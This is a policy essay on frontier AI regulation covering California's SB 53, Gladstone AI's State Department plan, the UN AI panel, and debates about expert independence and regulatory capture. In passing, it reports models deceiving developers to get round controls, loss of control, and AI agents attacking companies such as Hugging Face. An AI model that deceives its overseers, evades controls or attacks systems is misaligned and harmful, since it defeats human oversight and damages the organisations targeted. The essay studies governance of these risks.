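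The annual audits that the July text would have required from 2030 were closer to what the working group wanted. But each developer would have hired its own auditor, whereas Bommasani and colleagues valued outside evaluators for having no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. The audits would have started late because commenters on the March draft had pointed to a shortage of auditors. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had followed its safety protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge this, which would have helped against vague promises.

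### The September cuts

Legislators changed the bill again on 5 September. A second staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) for a hearing on 11 September, lists about a dozen ways legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the main points. The July text includes the July amendments.

| Recommendation in the report | July 2025 text | September 2025 text | Position at the end of 2026 |
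|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency about safety practices | Large developers describe their protocols "in specific detail" | Large developers describe their approach to ten topics | In force |
| Transparency about internal use | Risk assessments published | Confidential summaries to the state | In force |
| Outside evaluation | Annual audits from 2030 | No audits | No duty to have an audit; two acts of 2026 mainly concern who may carry one out |
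| Safe harbour for independent researchers | None | None | None in the act |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on catastrophic risk | Only employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents | In force, still without contractors |
| Incident reporting | Covers some incidents in which nobody is hurt | Most categories require actual harm | In force; first public summary due in January 2027 |
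| Adaptable thresholds | $100 million in revenue; attorney general can change the definition | $500 million for the heavier duties; a state department only advises | In force; first advice due by 1 January 2027 |
| Penalties (the report set no figure) | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million |

The maximum penalty fell from $10 million in the July text to $1 million in the September text, but the higher limit applied only to a company that knowingly broke the law, created a danger of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and had done so before. For a first violation of that kind, the July limit was already $1 million. For a late document that endangered nobody, it was $10,000, and a first offender who filed within 30 days of a warning would have paid nothing. The September text has no grace period and a single limit of $1 million, with the penalty depending on severity. In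 theory, this raised the maximum for minor paperwork failures a hundredfold, and the trade groups complained about it.

September's changes also widened the scope in one respect. A frontier developer with $50 million in revenue, which had no duties under the July text, now has to publish basic facts about its models and report critical incidents. But a company with $300 million in revenue moved from the full set of duties to the light one.

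The change to incident reporting has probably mattered most. The July version of the bill would have required a developer to report any loss of control that damaged property, even if nobody was hurt. The developer would also have had to report a model that deceived it to get round its controls, outside a test for that behaviour, even if this did not raise the risk of a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face a year later did some financial damage, so OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report it under those definitions, but it is doubtful that the enacted text requires this.

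SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. The July text only required them to disclose whether they could, and the list of topics in the September text leaves out shutdown.

### Did the report supply the content?

The report plainly shaped the law's findings. Its influence on the law's duties is harder to establish, because Wiener's SB 1047 had included safety protocols, audits, whistleblower protection and CalCompute before the report was written. Some smaller provisions borrow more clearly from the report. The law lets members of the public, as well as developers, report incidents, which follows the working group's advice to combine compulsory and voluntary reports. The criteria for reviewing the law's thresholds also come largely from the report.

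The report may have influenced SB 53 more through what it left out than through what it recommended. Bommasani and colleagues concentrated on transparency and did not propose a ban on releasing dangerous models. SB 53 has no such ban either, and the senator sponsoring it, who wanted the governor's signature, had good reason to follow the advice of the governor's experts.

SB 53 predates the report, so the report can't be the reason the bill exists. But the disclosure duties were added three weeks after the report's final text appeared, which is probably not a coincidence. Drafts from Wiener's office would largely settle how much the report influenced those duties. If the disclosure clauses were already there in February, the working group contributed mainly wording and respectability.

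### Did it give the governor cover?

Two of Newsom's three objections to SB 1047 also apply to SB 53. SB 53 covers only models with very large training runs and puts the heaviest duties on the richest companies. It also ignores the setting in which people use a system. Newsom signed it anyway, so those objections can't have been decisive on their own. This time he had an empirical analysis, and the bill was much milder.

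The Office of the Governor of California emphasized the expert report when it announced the signing. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), it wrote that the law "builds on recommendations" from a report "called for by Governor Newsom". In a statement included in the announcement, the three scholars who led the working group wrote that the act "moves us towards" their principles. Wiener's office made a stronger claim, that the bill "enacts" their recommendations.

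One would expect this whether the report gave Newsom political cover or changed his mind. A bill as strict as SB 1047 and backed by the report would have been a fair test, but the legislature never sent him one. Newsom did revive parts of SB 1047 by executive order in September 2026, but that was 15 months after the report and only after AI agents had attacked real companies. The delay is some evidence that the report had not persuaded him that stronger rules were needed.

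The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies, who opposed SB 53, also quoted the report in July and September to argue that the bill departed from the experts' findings, particularly by focusing on the size of the developer. Their objection about size had some merit. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs in its July letter, but SB 53 had no such threshold. The criticism seems to be left over from SB 1047.

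### Did industry bargaining set the strength?

The evidence for this is the strongest, since the September analysis says outright that legislators made the cuts to meet opponents' concerns. Many of the cuts also match what the Chamber of Commerce coalition had asked for in July:

- The attorney general lost the power to redefine who is covered.
- A catastrophe now had to come from a single incident, with "scheme, or course of conduct" deleted.
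- Risks from publicly available information no longer counted.
- Safety plans needed less detail.
- Companies could put the transparency report in an existing model card.

Legislators conceded more on contractors than the letter requested. The coalition objected to calling contractors "employees" but suggested a new category, "covered person", that would have included both contractors and employees. The September text dropped contractors altogether, and committee staff pointed out that outside testers lost their protection as a result.

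The coalition got only some of what it wanted. It asked for at least 60 days to correct violations but got none. It also wanted the law to focus on a model's risk instead of the developer's size, but legislators raised the revenue threshold fivefold instead. It still opposed the bill unless amended. Individual developers were more supportive. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. After the signing, Meta told KQED that the law was a positive step.

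It is unclear who asked for the audits to be removed. The coalition could not have objected to them in its July letter, which it wrote four days before the hearing at which Wiener accepted them. Newsom's staff may have asked, since Wiener thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation". Some of what looks like bargaining with industry may have been bargaining with the governor, who had industry's views in mind. Records of meetings between 16 July and 5 September would help to distinguish the two.

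### Would it have passed anyway?

Without the expert report, the legislature would probably still have passed a frontier AI bill. It had approved SB 1047 the year before without one, and the privacy committee backed the stronger July version of SB 53 by 10–0. The Senate's unanimous vote for SB 53 is poor evidence of support for a disclosure law, because the bill then contained none of the disclosure duties. The main uncertainty is whether Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, would have signed a disclosure law without the report.

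New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul, who had apparently commissioned no report comparable to California's, signed it in December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. So a governor can sign a frontier AI law without an expert report of her own, and can still negotiate equally large concessions. The comparison with California is imperfect because Hochul had SB 53 to copy. If the Californian report made SB 53 easier to sign, New York benefited indirectly.

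Most likely, the working group shaped the bill's subject and language and made it easier for Newsom to sign, while bargaining determined how much the law would require. A disclosure law might well have passed without the report, perhaps a year later.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with annual audits, which will start two years before the audits that California dropped would have. Bommasani and colleagues had noted in their report that Illinois and New York were already considering bills with annual third-party audits.

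## Reports that changed the debate more than the law

California's working group reported to a governor who was about to receive a bill on the same subject, but most expert reports on AI don't coincide with such a bill. Gladstone AI's plan for the US State Department and the first report from a United Nations panel made headlines in many countries, but neither has led directly to a law.

### The State Department's commission

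Gladstone, a four-person company run by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, began briefing American officials on AI in 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, officials at many of the early briefings agreed that the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible for them. Late that year the company found a receptive office, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which handles chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The bureau invited bids for a report in October 2022, and Gladstone won the $250,000 contract a month before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

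The bureau had to make a fairly narrow decision about whether to add AI to the risks it monitors, but Gladstone gave it a plan for regulating the whole frontier industry. In GZERO's interview *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris says the 200 or more people consulted included company executives, worried researchers and sceptics. Government specialists in weapons of mass destruction also attended workshops where they tried to find flaws in the recommendations.

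Harris and colleagues proposed four steps:

1. For the first one to three years, the executive branch would impose interim safety rules, set up an "AI Observatory" to follow the technology, and tighten controls on the chip supply chain.
2. The government would use the time gained to train officials, write contingency plans and fund safety research.
3. Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to write rules and issue licences. It would also make developers liable for harm and define emergency powers.
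4. The US would then extend the system abroad through international law, an agency to check compliance, and joint supply-chain controls with its allies.

The plan judges how strict the rules should be by a "breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that matches the best existing one. Its example regime aims for 18 months to match GPT-4. Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, according to outside estimates. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would complete about 1.9 × 10^22 in 18 months, so regulators would have to stop any unlicensed group from using more than about 1,000 such chips, a very small number by industry standards even in 2024.

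TIME reported other proposals from the full 247-page document. Training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would be illegal, and the authors suggested a limit just above the level used for GPT-4 as an example. Officials would also "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail terms. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the training limit was "extremely unlikely to be adopted" without "some kind of exogenous shock".

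Gladstone AI (2024) released a shorter guide for Congress in June. It recommended licences for developers, chip suppliers and data centres, along with a liability regime, whistleblower protection and open hearings. It also recommended that developers show with high confidence that a model would be safe before they start developing it.

### Extinction in the report and in the headlines

The plan became famous for its claim that advanced AI could, in the worst case, "pose an extinction-level threat to the human species". But in the 13-page executive summary, the word "extinction" appears only in the footnote that defines catastrophic risk and in the title of a news article in the bibliography.

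The evidence for the phrase is thin, as the authors partly admit. *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (Krietzberg, 2024) quotes them as saying there is "no direct empirical evidence" that a future human-level AI would behave dangerously, and none that it would behave safely. The plan includes some probabilities, from 4% to 20%, but Edouard Harris later said that only five to ten people had been asked. *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene*, a CNN story by Egan, reports that the question was about an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, not extinction, and that the authors warned that the answers were informal and probably biased.

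TIME and CNN both used "extinction-level" in their headlines, but they kept the quotation marks and said that the government had only commissioned the report. Other outlets were less careful. Giant Freakin Robot ran *Extinction Level Threat From AI Confirmed By Government Report*, although nobody had confirmed the threat and the report had a disclaimer on its first page that its views were not the government's. TweakTown called the document "the US State Department report". VentureBeat chose a calmer headline that led with the proposals, *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*.

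The emphasis on extinction may have hurt the plan, because people who read only the headline would have had only its weakest part to argue about. David Bader, a data scientist whom Krietzberg interviewed, doubted that human-level AI was close and saw "a lot of hype", but still liked the five lines of effort and the recommendation to secure the supply chain.

### What happened to Gladstone's proposals

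| Proposal | Position in December 2026 | Similar idea in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal licensing agency | Not enacted | Approval before release, in the MONITOR Act |
| Ban on training above a compute limit | Not enacted | A pause on advanced development, in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| Liability regime for AI harm | Not enacted federally | Liability for unintended actions, in the draft SAFE AI Act |
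| Emergency powers over AI | No AI statute, though officials have used export controls | Emergency halt orders, in the draft SAFE AI Act |
| Whistleblower protection | Partial, in California and Illinois | Among the gaps British MPs identified |
| Tighter chip controls | Partly adopted, through regulations | Licences for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad |
| International agency to check compliance | Does not exist | Proposals for an international convention |

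Federal policy moved away from the plan, then moved back toward it. Goodwin's *America's AI Action Plan Emphasizes Governance and Risk Management* (2025) describes a White House strategy, published in July 2025, that emphasized risk management over strict regulation.

The resemblance between the plan and the 2026 bills is weak evidence that the plan influenced them. OpenAI's chief executive had asked Congress for licensing in May 2023, and Anderljung and co-authors discussed it two months later, so legislators could have got the idea elsewhere. The attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 are also a more obvious reason for the renewed interest than a report from two years earlier. They look very much like the shock Allen had in mind. Gladstone's briefings may have made some officials more ready to act when the attacks came, but outsiders can't measure that.

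### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members on 12 February 2026. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates, and they serve for three years in a personal capacity. Two are from the US despite its vote. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines.

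The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared on 1 July, after the panel first met on 3 March. The panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The report covers many more topics than the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, including children's rights, education, farming and languages, and it discusses AI's benefits at length. In India, for example, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for a diabetic eye disease. The screening worked because clinics could already provide follow-up treatment.

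Much of the report is about who controls the technology. The US has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and the rest of the world has 10%. The panel also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. On safety, it finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and a growing number of cases in which they don't. The break-in at Hugging Face later that month was a much larger case than any the panel could have cited.

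The panel also describes the evidence dilemma, but its executive summary warns only about acting too late, not too early, so it favours early action more than a neutral summary would. The report also says a proposed Global Fund on AI "may help" countries that can't afford their own infrastructure, which is close to a recommendation. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration but UN’s Vision Entrenches It* objects that a fund relying on contributions from big technology companies could deepen the dependence it is meant to reduce.

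*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) instead criticizes the report's definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". The OECD's 2019 definition mentioned "human-defined objectives", but the panel's doesn't mention people. The complaint is fair to the definition, which officials may well copy, but less fair to the report as a whole, in which the panel says plainly that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release.

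### Seven headlines from one report

News outlets presented the panel's report very differently. Pakistan's Express Tribune ran the Reuters story under the headline *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The Jerusalem Post ran nearly the same text under a headline about AI outpacing science and government policy, but its browser tab title was *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, a claim the panel did not make.

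Euronews' *Window to control AI is narrowing as UN warns of growing inequality* (2026) gave inequality as much prominence as control of AI. *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026), published by the technology site Engadget, had a subheading that described AI as "neither inherently good nor bad". Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) mentioned no danger in its headline. UN News, the UN's own news service, chose an optimistic headline, *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment* (2026).

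Most of these headlines are defensible, because a report on seven broad subjects can support many headlines. The clearest error is in Massoud (2026), *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, which attributes the warning to the UN. According to the panel's disclaimer, the report does not represent the views of the United Nations. Some outlets made the same mistake when they attributed Gladstone's report to the State Department.

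The press release contributed a lot to the alarming coverage of the report. In it, the United Nations (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Reuters opened its story with a paraphrase of that sentence and attributed it to the whole panel. The executive summary says more mildly that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Experts who want accurate coverage should therefore probably take as much care with the quotations in the press release as with the report.

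### Scientific credibility and political legitimacy

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke describes the panel's basic difficulty. Governments trust a scientific body more if they have some say in it and may ignore its results if they have none, but too much government influence damages the science. Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

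The UN's climate and biodiversity panels let governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists assess the evidence. Each cycle takes six to seven years for climate and about three for biodiversity, but the AI panel has to report every year. In the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the AI panel, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The founding resolution left the panel to write its own rules of procedure, including those on reviewing drafts, without guidance from governments.

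This independence should help the panel's credibility, though four of its 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies. Its speed is more of a problem, since four months is very little time for outside review of a report this broad. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had warned that including more countries and subjects would win political support but make the work slower and less clear. The panel still worked quickly, but the seven headlines suggest that it had trouble being clear.

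Legitimacy is an even harder problem for the UN's scientific panel on AI. The United States, which has three-quarters of the measured computing power, voted against appointing the panel's members, so the panel has the least political support in the country where its findings matter most. Governments discussed the preliminary report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The next report is due before they meet again in New York in May 2027.

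### Whether public discussion reaches Congress

A report can also work indirectly, if news coverage gets the public talking and politicians respond. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) tested whether politicians respond to public discussion, using about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles from 2017 to 2019. Schiff counted them by week and used models that allow for each series' own trend. The table shows how congressional tweeting changed in weeks when public tweeting was one standard deviation higher, a fairly large but not unusual rise.

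| Subject of the tweets | Extra congressional tweets a week | Increase over the average | Probability of so large a result by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.3% |
| Innovation and the economy | 0.46 | 20.2% | 1.5% |
| Ethics and social harm | 0.26 | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| International competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 73.3% |

Congress appeared to have little effect on the public in return, at about 2%. Schiff concludes that the public leads policymakers' attention to AI, but only when people discuss AI in general or its economic side.

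The ethics estimate is still a 13% increase, and Congress posted fewer than two tweets on ethics in an average week, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Schiff also warns against reading the results as proof of cause, since an outside event could have prompted both the public and Congress to tweet in the same week. People who tweet with #AI aren't representative of voters, and an extra tweet or two from all of Congress is a much smaller response than a law. The study also ends almost three years before ChatGPT and has no category for catastrophic risk, so it can't show how Congress responds to a warning like Gladstone's.

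### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

Critics of the Gladstone plan also worried that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser quoted by Krietzberg, thinks that governments should deal with "very concrete" present harms first and that there is "no science" in extinction risk.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction argument in three online experiments, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They showed 10,800 participants news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits, then asked how worried they were about different risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Participants in all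 the groups worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry to divide up. It doesn't settle the question for legislatures, which have a fixed amount of time. A committee that uses its one AI hearing of the year to discuss extinction can't use it to discuss hiring software. The participants also saw only a few headlines, and seeing them for years might have a different effect.

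Public support for regulation was already broad when Gladstone published its report. In polling cited by TIME from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for safety rules, 77% of voters thought the government should do more to regulate AI. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Congress had still passed none of the main frontier AI bills by December 2026. These polls mostly measure whether voters favour regulation, not whether they care enough about it to change their vote.

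### Why California's report had more effect

California's report went to a governor who could sign its ideas into law, and Scott Wiener already had a bill that could include them. The report also mostly recommended transparency.

Gladstone's customer was a bureau that monitors weapons and has no power over domestic AI law. Congress had no frontier AI bill close to passing, an election was eight months away, and the administration that took office afterwards wanted less regulation. Gladstone's plan also called for major changes, including a new agency and criminal penalties. The UN panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, and the General Assembly can't regulate a company in California.

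Three cases are too few to show whether a report's effect on the law depends on a waiting bill, a sponsor in office, good timing or modest demands, because all four explanations fit the cases. SB 1047 had the same sponsor and still failed, which suggests that modest demands are important. New York then passed a law without commissioning a comparable report. Congress has so far passed no frontier AI bill, so Gladstone's lack of success may reflect Congress more than the plan.

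Famous reports are also a poor sample for judging how reports affect law, because an unpublicized memo that changed a clause in a bill would not have made the news. Even the record of the Gladstone case is incomplete, because the State Department did not tell TIME whether it had added AI to the risks that the bureau monitors. The plan may therefore have done what the bureau commissioned it to do.

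## Whether the authors are independent

Most legislators cannot check the technical claims in an expert report, so they have to decide how far to trust its authors. Critics often call authors biased without saying what kind of bias they mean. The word can refer to at least five separate worries, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

| Worry | How it could distort a report | Good evidence of it | Weak evidence |
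|---|---|---|---|
| Money from industry | Authors soften advice that would cost the payer | The payer could edit the text, or paid authors reach kinder conclusions than unpaid ones | A company's name in the acknowledgements |
| Money from donors with a cause | Authors study the donor's favourite risks and neglect others | Grant terms that fix the subject or the answer | The donor's known opinions |
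| Movement of staff | Authors avoid offending a future employer | Job talks that overlapped with the writing | A later job on its own |
| Shared outlook | Nobody in the group questions an assumption | Informed outsiders disagree and the report ignores them | Authors who know one another |
| Control by the commissioning government | Officials remove unwelcome findings | Drafts from before and after official review | Public funding |

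Medical researchers have tested for bias from industry money by comparing large numbers of studies. Andreas Lundh and colleagues found in a 2017 Cochrane review that drug and device studies with industry sponsors had favourable conclusions more often than studies without them. Nobody seems to have done this for reports on AI, and it would be difficult because few of them answer the same question.

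### Job moves after the Carnegie report

In the footnotes to Carnegie's November 2026 report on SB 53, Ziosi and the other writers are unusually frank about where contributors now work. Of the 18 writers and advisers, two have gone to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, and one each to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Californian office that receives incident reports. The one at Anthropic, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also co-led the working group whose advice shaped SB 53.

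The footnotes give no dates for these moves. An author who was discussing a job with Anthropic while drafting advice on how to regulate it would have had a serious conflict of interest, unlike one whom the company approached months later. The report shows little sign of leniency toward developers, since its writers want California to get more information about serious incidents and to strengthen outside assessment. But readers can't know what the same people would have written with no prospect of such jobs.

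The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a government testing body has to hire people from frontier companies, because hardly anyone else has the skills. It recommends recusal rules and cooling-off periods. OpenAI's proposal for temporary "tours of duty" in government for AI researchers includes neither.

### Donors, advisers and election money

Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, one of whose researchers helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant and that the next wave of such money, estimated at $40 billion a year, depends on two stock-market listings. This complicates the accusation that donors pay for alarm, because if the donors' wealth is in AI shares, a group that calls for a halt to development risks its own future income.

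Donors have paid for advisers inside government too. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would constrain companies now. Horizon says it takes no policy positions and that the host offices direct the fellows' work.

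That is a good answer to the suspicion that donors give the fellows orders, but a weaker one to the suspicion about how fellows are selected. If a programme mostly attracts people who already worry about catastrophe, donors don't have to instruct them. A fair test would compare the fellows' advice with that of applicants who narrowly missed a place and found similar jobs.

The accusations have since become more partisan. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of Anthropic fund organisations that warn about AI. The Trump administration has attacked effective altruism, a movement with many followers in AI safety, for promoting "doom". Critics called the attack a distraction from growing public concern, according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Funding from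 a company's allies is a reason to check the grant terms, but it doesn't show that the company controls the warnings. A shared outlook is harder to rule out than company control. The British MPs who wrote *Guardrails for growth* belong to none of these networks and still found many of the same gaps, but they had questioned many of the same people.

Much larger sums have gone into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies and their leaders to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. The donors want different policies. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of a16z gave $25 million each to the Leading the Future network, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million, according to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026). The network wants one federal law to replace state AI laws. Anthropic's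 chief executive gave $1 million to a group that favours regulation, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). By Gage's count, safety and populist groups outspent the industry-backed side in the midterms by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. These figures show that companies want to influence legislators, but they can't be used to judge whether a particular report is accurate.

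Government control of a report is most suspect when the officials who commission it also regulate the industry. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the White House's SI Force commissioned a report in October on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. By December, the SI Force was telling developers to hire auditors. If its report endorses what officials are already doing, outsiders should ask to see earlier drafts.

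### Two companies' plans for federal law

A company has an obvious interest in the policies it proposes, so readers can go straight to what the company is asking for. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law based on state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic (2026) released its Advanced AI Framework eight days later.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
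|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | "Large" developers and "the most capable" models, with no figures | Developers of models above 10^25 operations that also have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits, and government testing before release | An outside evaluator who publishes a review of the company's risk report |
| Power to stop a model | None | Yes, with several possible designs |
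| State laws on the same risks | Congress overrides them | Congress leaves them alone unless federal law is at least as strong as the framework |

The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed OpenAI's blueprint clause by clause and found that it never defines "severe risk", although its proposals on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. Such gaps can last for years. In 2022 Congress required companies to report serious cyber incidents, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI also proposes that CAISI, the government's testing body, work with the companies to develop the missing measurements of loss of control and recursive self-improvement. The institute considers this the plan's most durable source of influence, because whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous.

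The timing could also favour developers. Congress can override state laws as soon as it passes a statute, while CAISI would need years to develop its tests. OpenAI says the override should accompany a comprehensive federal framework, but Congress could enact a complete one long before anyone can run the tests, and SB 53 would no longer apply in the meantime. Even once the tests were ready, developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute calls this "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission" and suggests a time-limited extension instead.

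OpenAI and its largest rivals would benefit from this plan because they would have one set of rules and no government veto. Federal agencies could not use frontier systems without a recognised safety evaluation. The institute thinks this could push agencies to buy from a short list of established companies.

Anthropic's framework is stricter and more specific. It would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer, and a public agency might rate them and assign the best ones to companies at random. But the framework is vague about enforcement. Anthropic lists ways to block a model without choosing one, gives no figures for fines, and doesn't say how large a "significant risk" of catastrophe has to be. Its definition of a critical incident is close to SB 53's, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might again not count. Anthropic's condition on state laws is also weaker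 than it looks, because a federal law would only have to match the framework. The framework gives companies 15 days to report an incident, so Congress could satisfy the condition and still replace New York's 72-hour deadline.

Anthropic would benefit from its own framework, though less obviously than OpenAI does from its plan. The framework requires a risk report every six months and an outside review of it. Anthropic already does much of this work, since it publishes such reports and lets METR review them, while a rival that does neither would have more new work to take on. Anthropic should probably have let others judge whether the framework is "the strongest policy proposal from any frontier lab or policymaker to date", as it claims.

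### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist as well as an adviser to President Trump, uses "regulatory capture" for companies that seek rules to hurt their competitors. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, has the full wording). The charge needs four premises:

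1. The companies exaggerate the danger.
2. The rules carry fixed costs that large companies can bear and small ones can't.
3. The companies behind the rules would gain more from weaker competition than they would lose by complying.
4. Governments are adopting the rules because of these companies.

Sacks argued in September 2026 that the risks are exaggerated, telling CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks also suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off new calls for reform, was "orchestrated". Even if the resignation helped Anthropic's argument, that doesn't show that the company arranged it. After the summer's attacks, it is also hard to argue that cyber risks are exaggerated, though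 this can still be argued about the risk of extinction.

The point about fixed costs is stronger. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks wrote in November that big labs can absorb these costs, but that the approach "does not work at all" for the many small custom models businesses use. Most of those models would fall outside Anthropic's June framework, because their makers have neither the computing power nor the revenue to qualify. The burden would fall on a challenger just above the threshold. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would be 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.1% for one earning $20 billion. Raising the threshold would help the challenger, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and customise.

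People usually answer the premise about gains by saying that the rules would burden their proposers most. The companies with the most capable models would be the first to face tests, waiting periods and possible bans, and under Anthropic's framework the fines would rise with worldwide revenue. Amodei also replied in 2025 that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, according to Crypto News Navigator. The argument about burdens is good but incomplete, because a company can gain from a rule that burdens it heavily if the rule burdens its rivals more. Requiring risk reports might have that effect, since Anthropic already writes them, but a compulsory wait is much less likely to, because it gives everyone behind the leader time to catch up.

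*When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (Provos, 2026) argues that Anthropic's plan would create a "permissioned market" that binds lawful American companies while open-weight models spread beyond its reach. If so, the plan may be bad policy, but it would also be a poor way for Anthropic to protect its business, since customers could switch to the open models.

CSIS found that the stricter state bills failed and that the modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. Companies have influenced what the laws require, but most of the visible industry pressure in California was for a weaker bill. Anthropic's endorsement doesn't support Sacks's claim that the company was "principally responsible" for three states' legislation.

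Sacks's narrower complaint about antitrust law has better support. In September, Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if they wished, but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" or for an approval process that would supersede product liability (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). OpenAI's blueprint does ask for "legal certainty" when developers share safety information. The Institute for Security and Technology reads this as a request for antitrust protection, and warns that companies could use the same channel to coordinate when they release models. Existing protection for sharing information about cyber threats covers a much narrower range of information.

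Critics on the right and left agree that the companies should not design the rules. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big business doesn't need to capture regulations it created. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. A self-interested proposal can still be good, but having someone else set the thresholds, benchmarks and definitions is a sensible precaution, because a small change in their wording can be worth a lot of money.

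### Remedies and how they have worked elsewhere

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for conflicts of interest. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, requires authors to declare conflicts at the start. It adopted that policy in 2011, 23 years after its founding, following an outside review requested by the UN secretary-general and the panel's chair. But disclosure can backfire. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers paid to push the estimates up. Advisers who had to disclose this gave more biased advice, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough.

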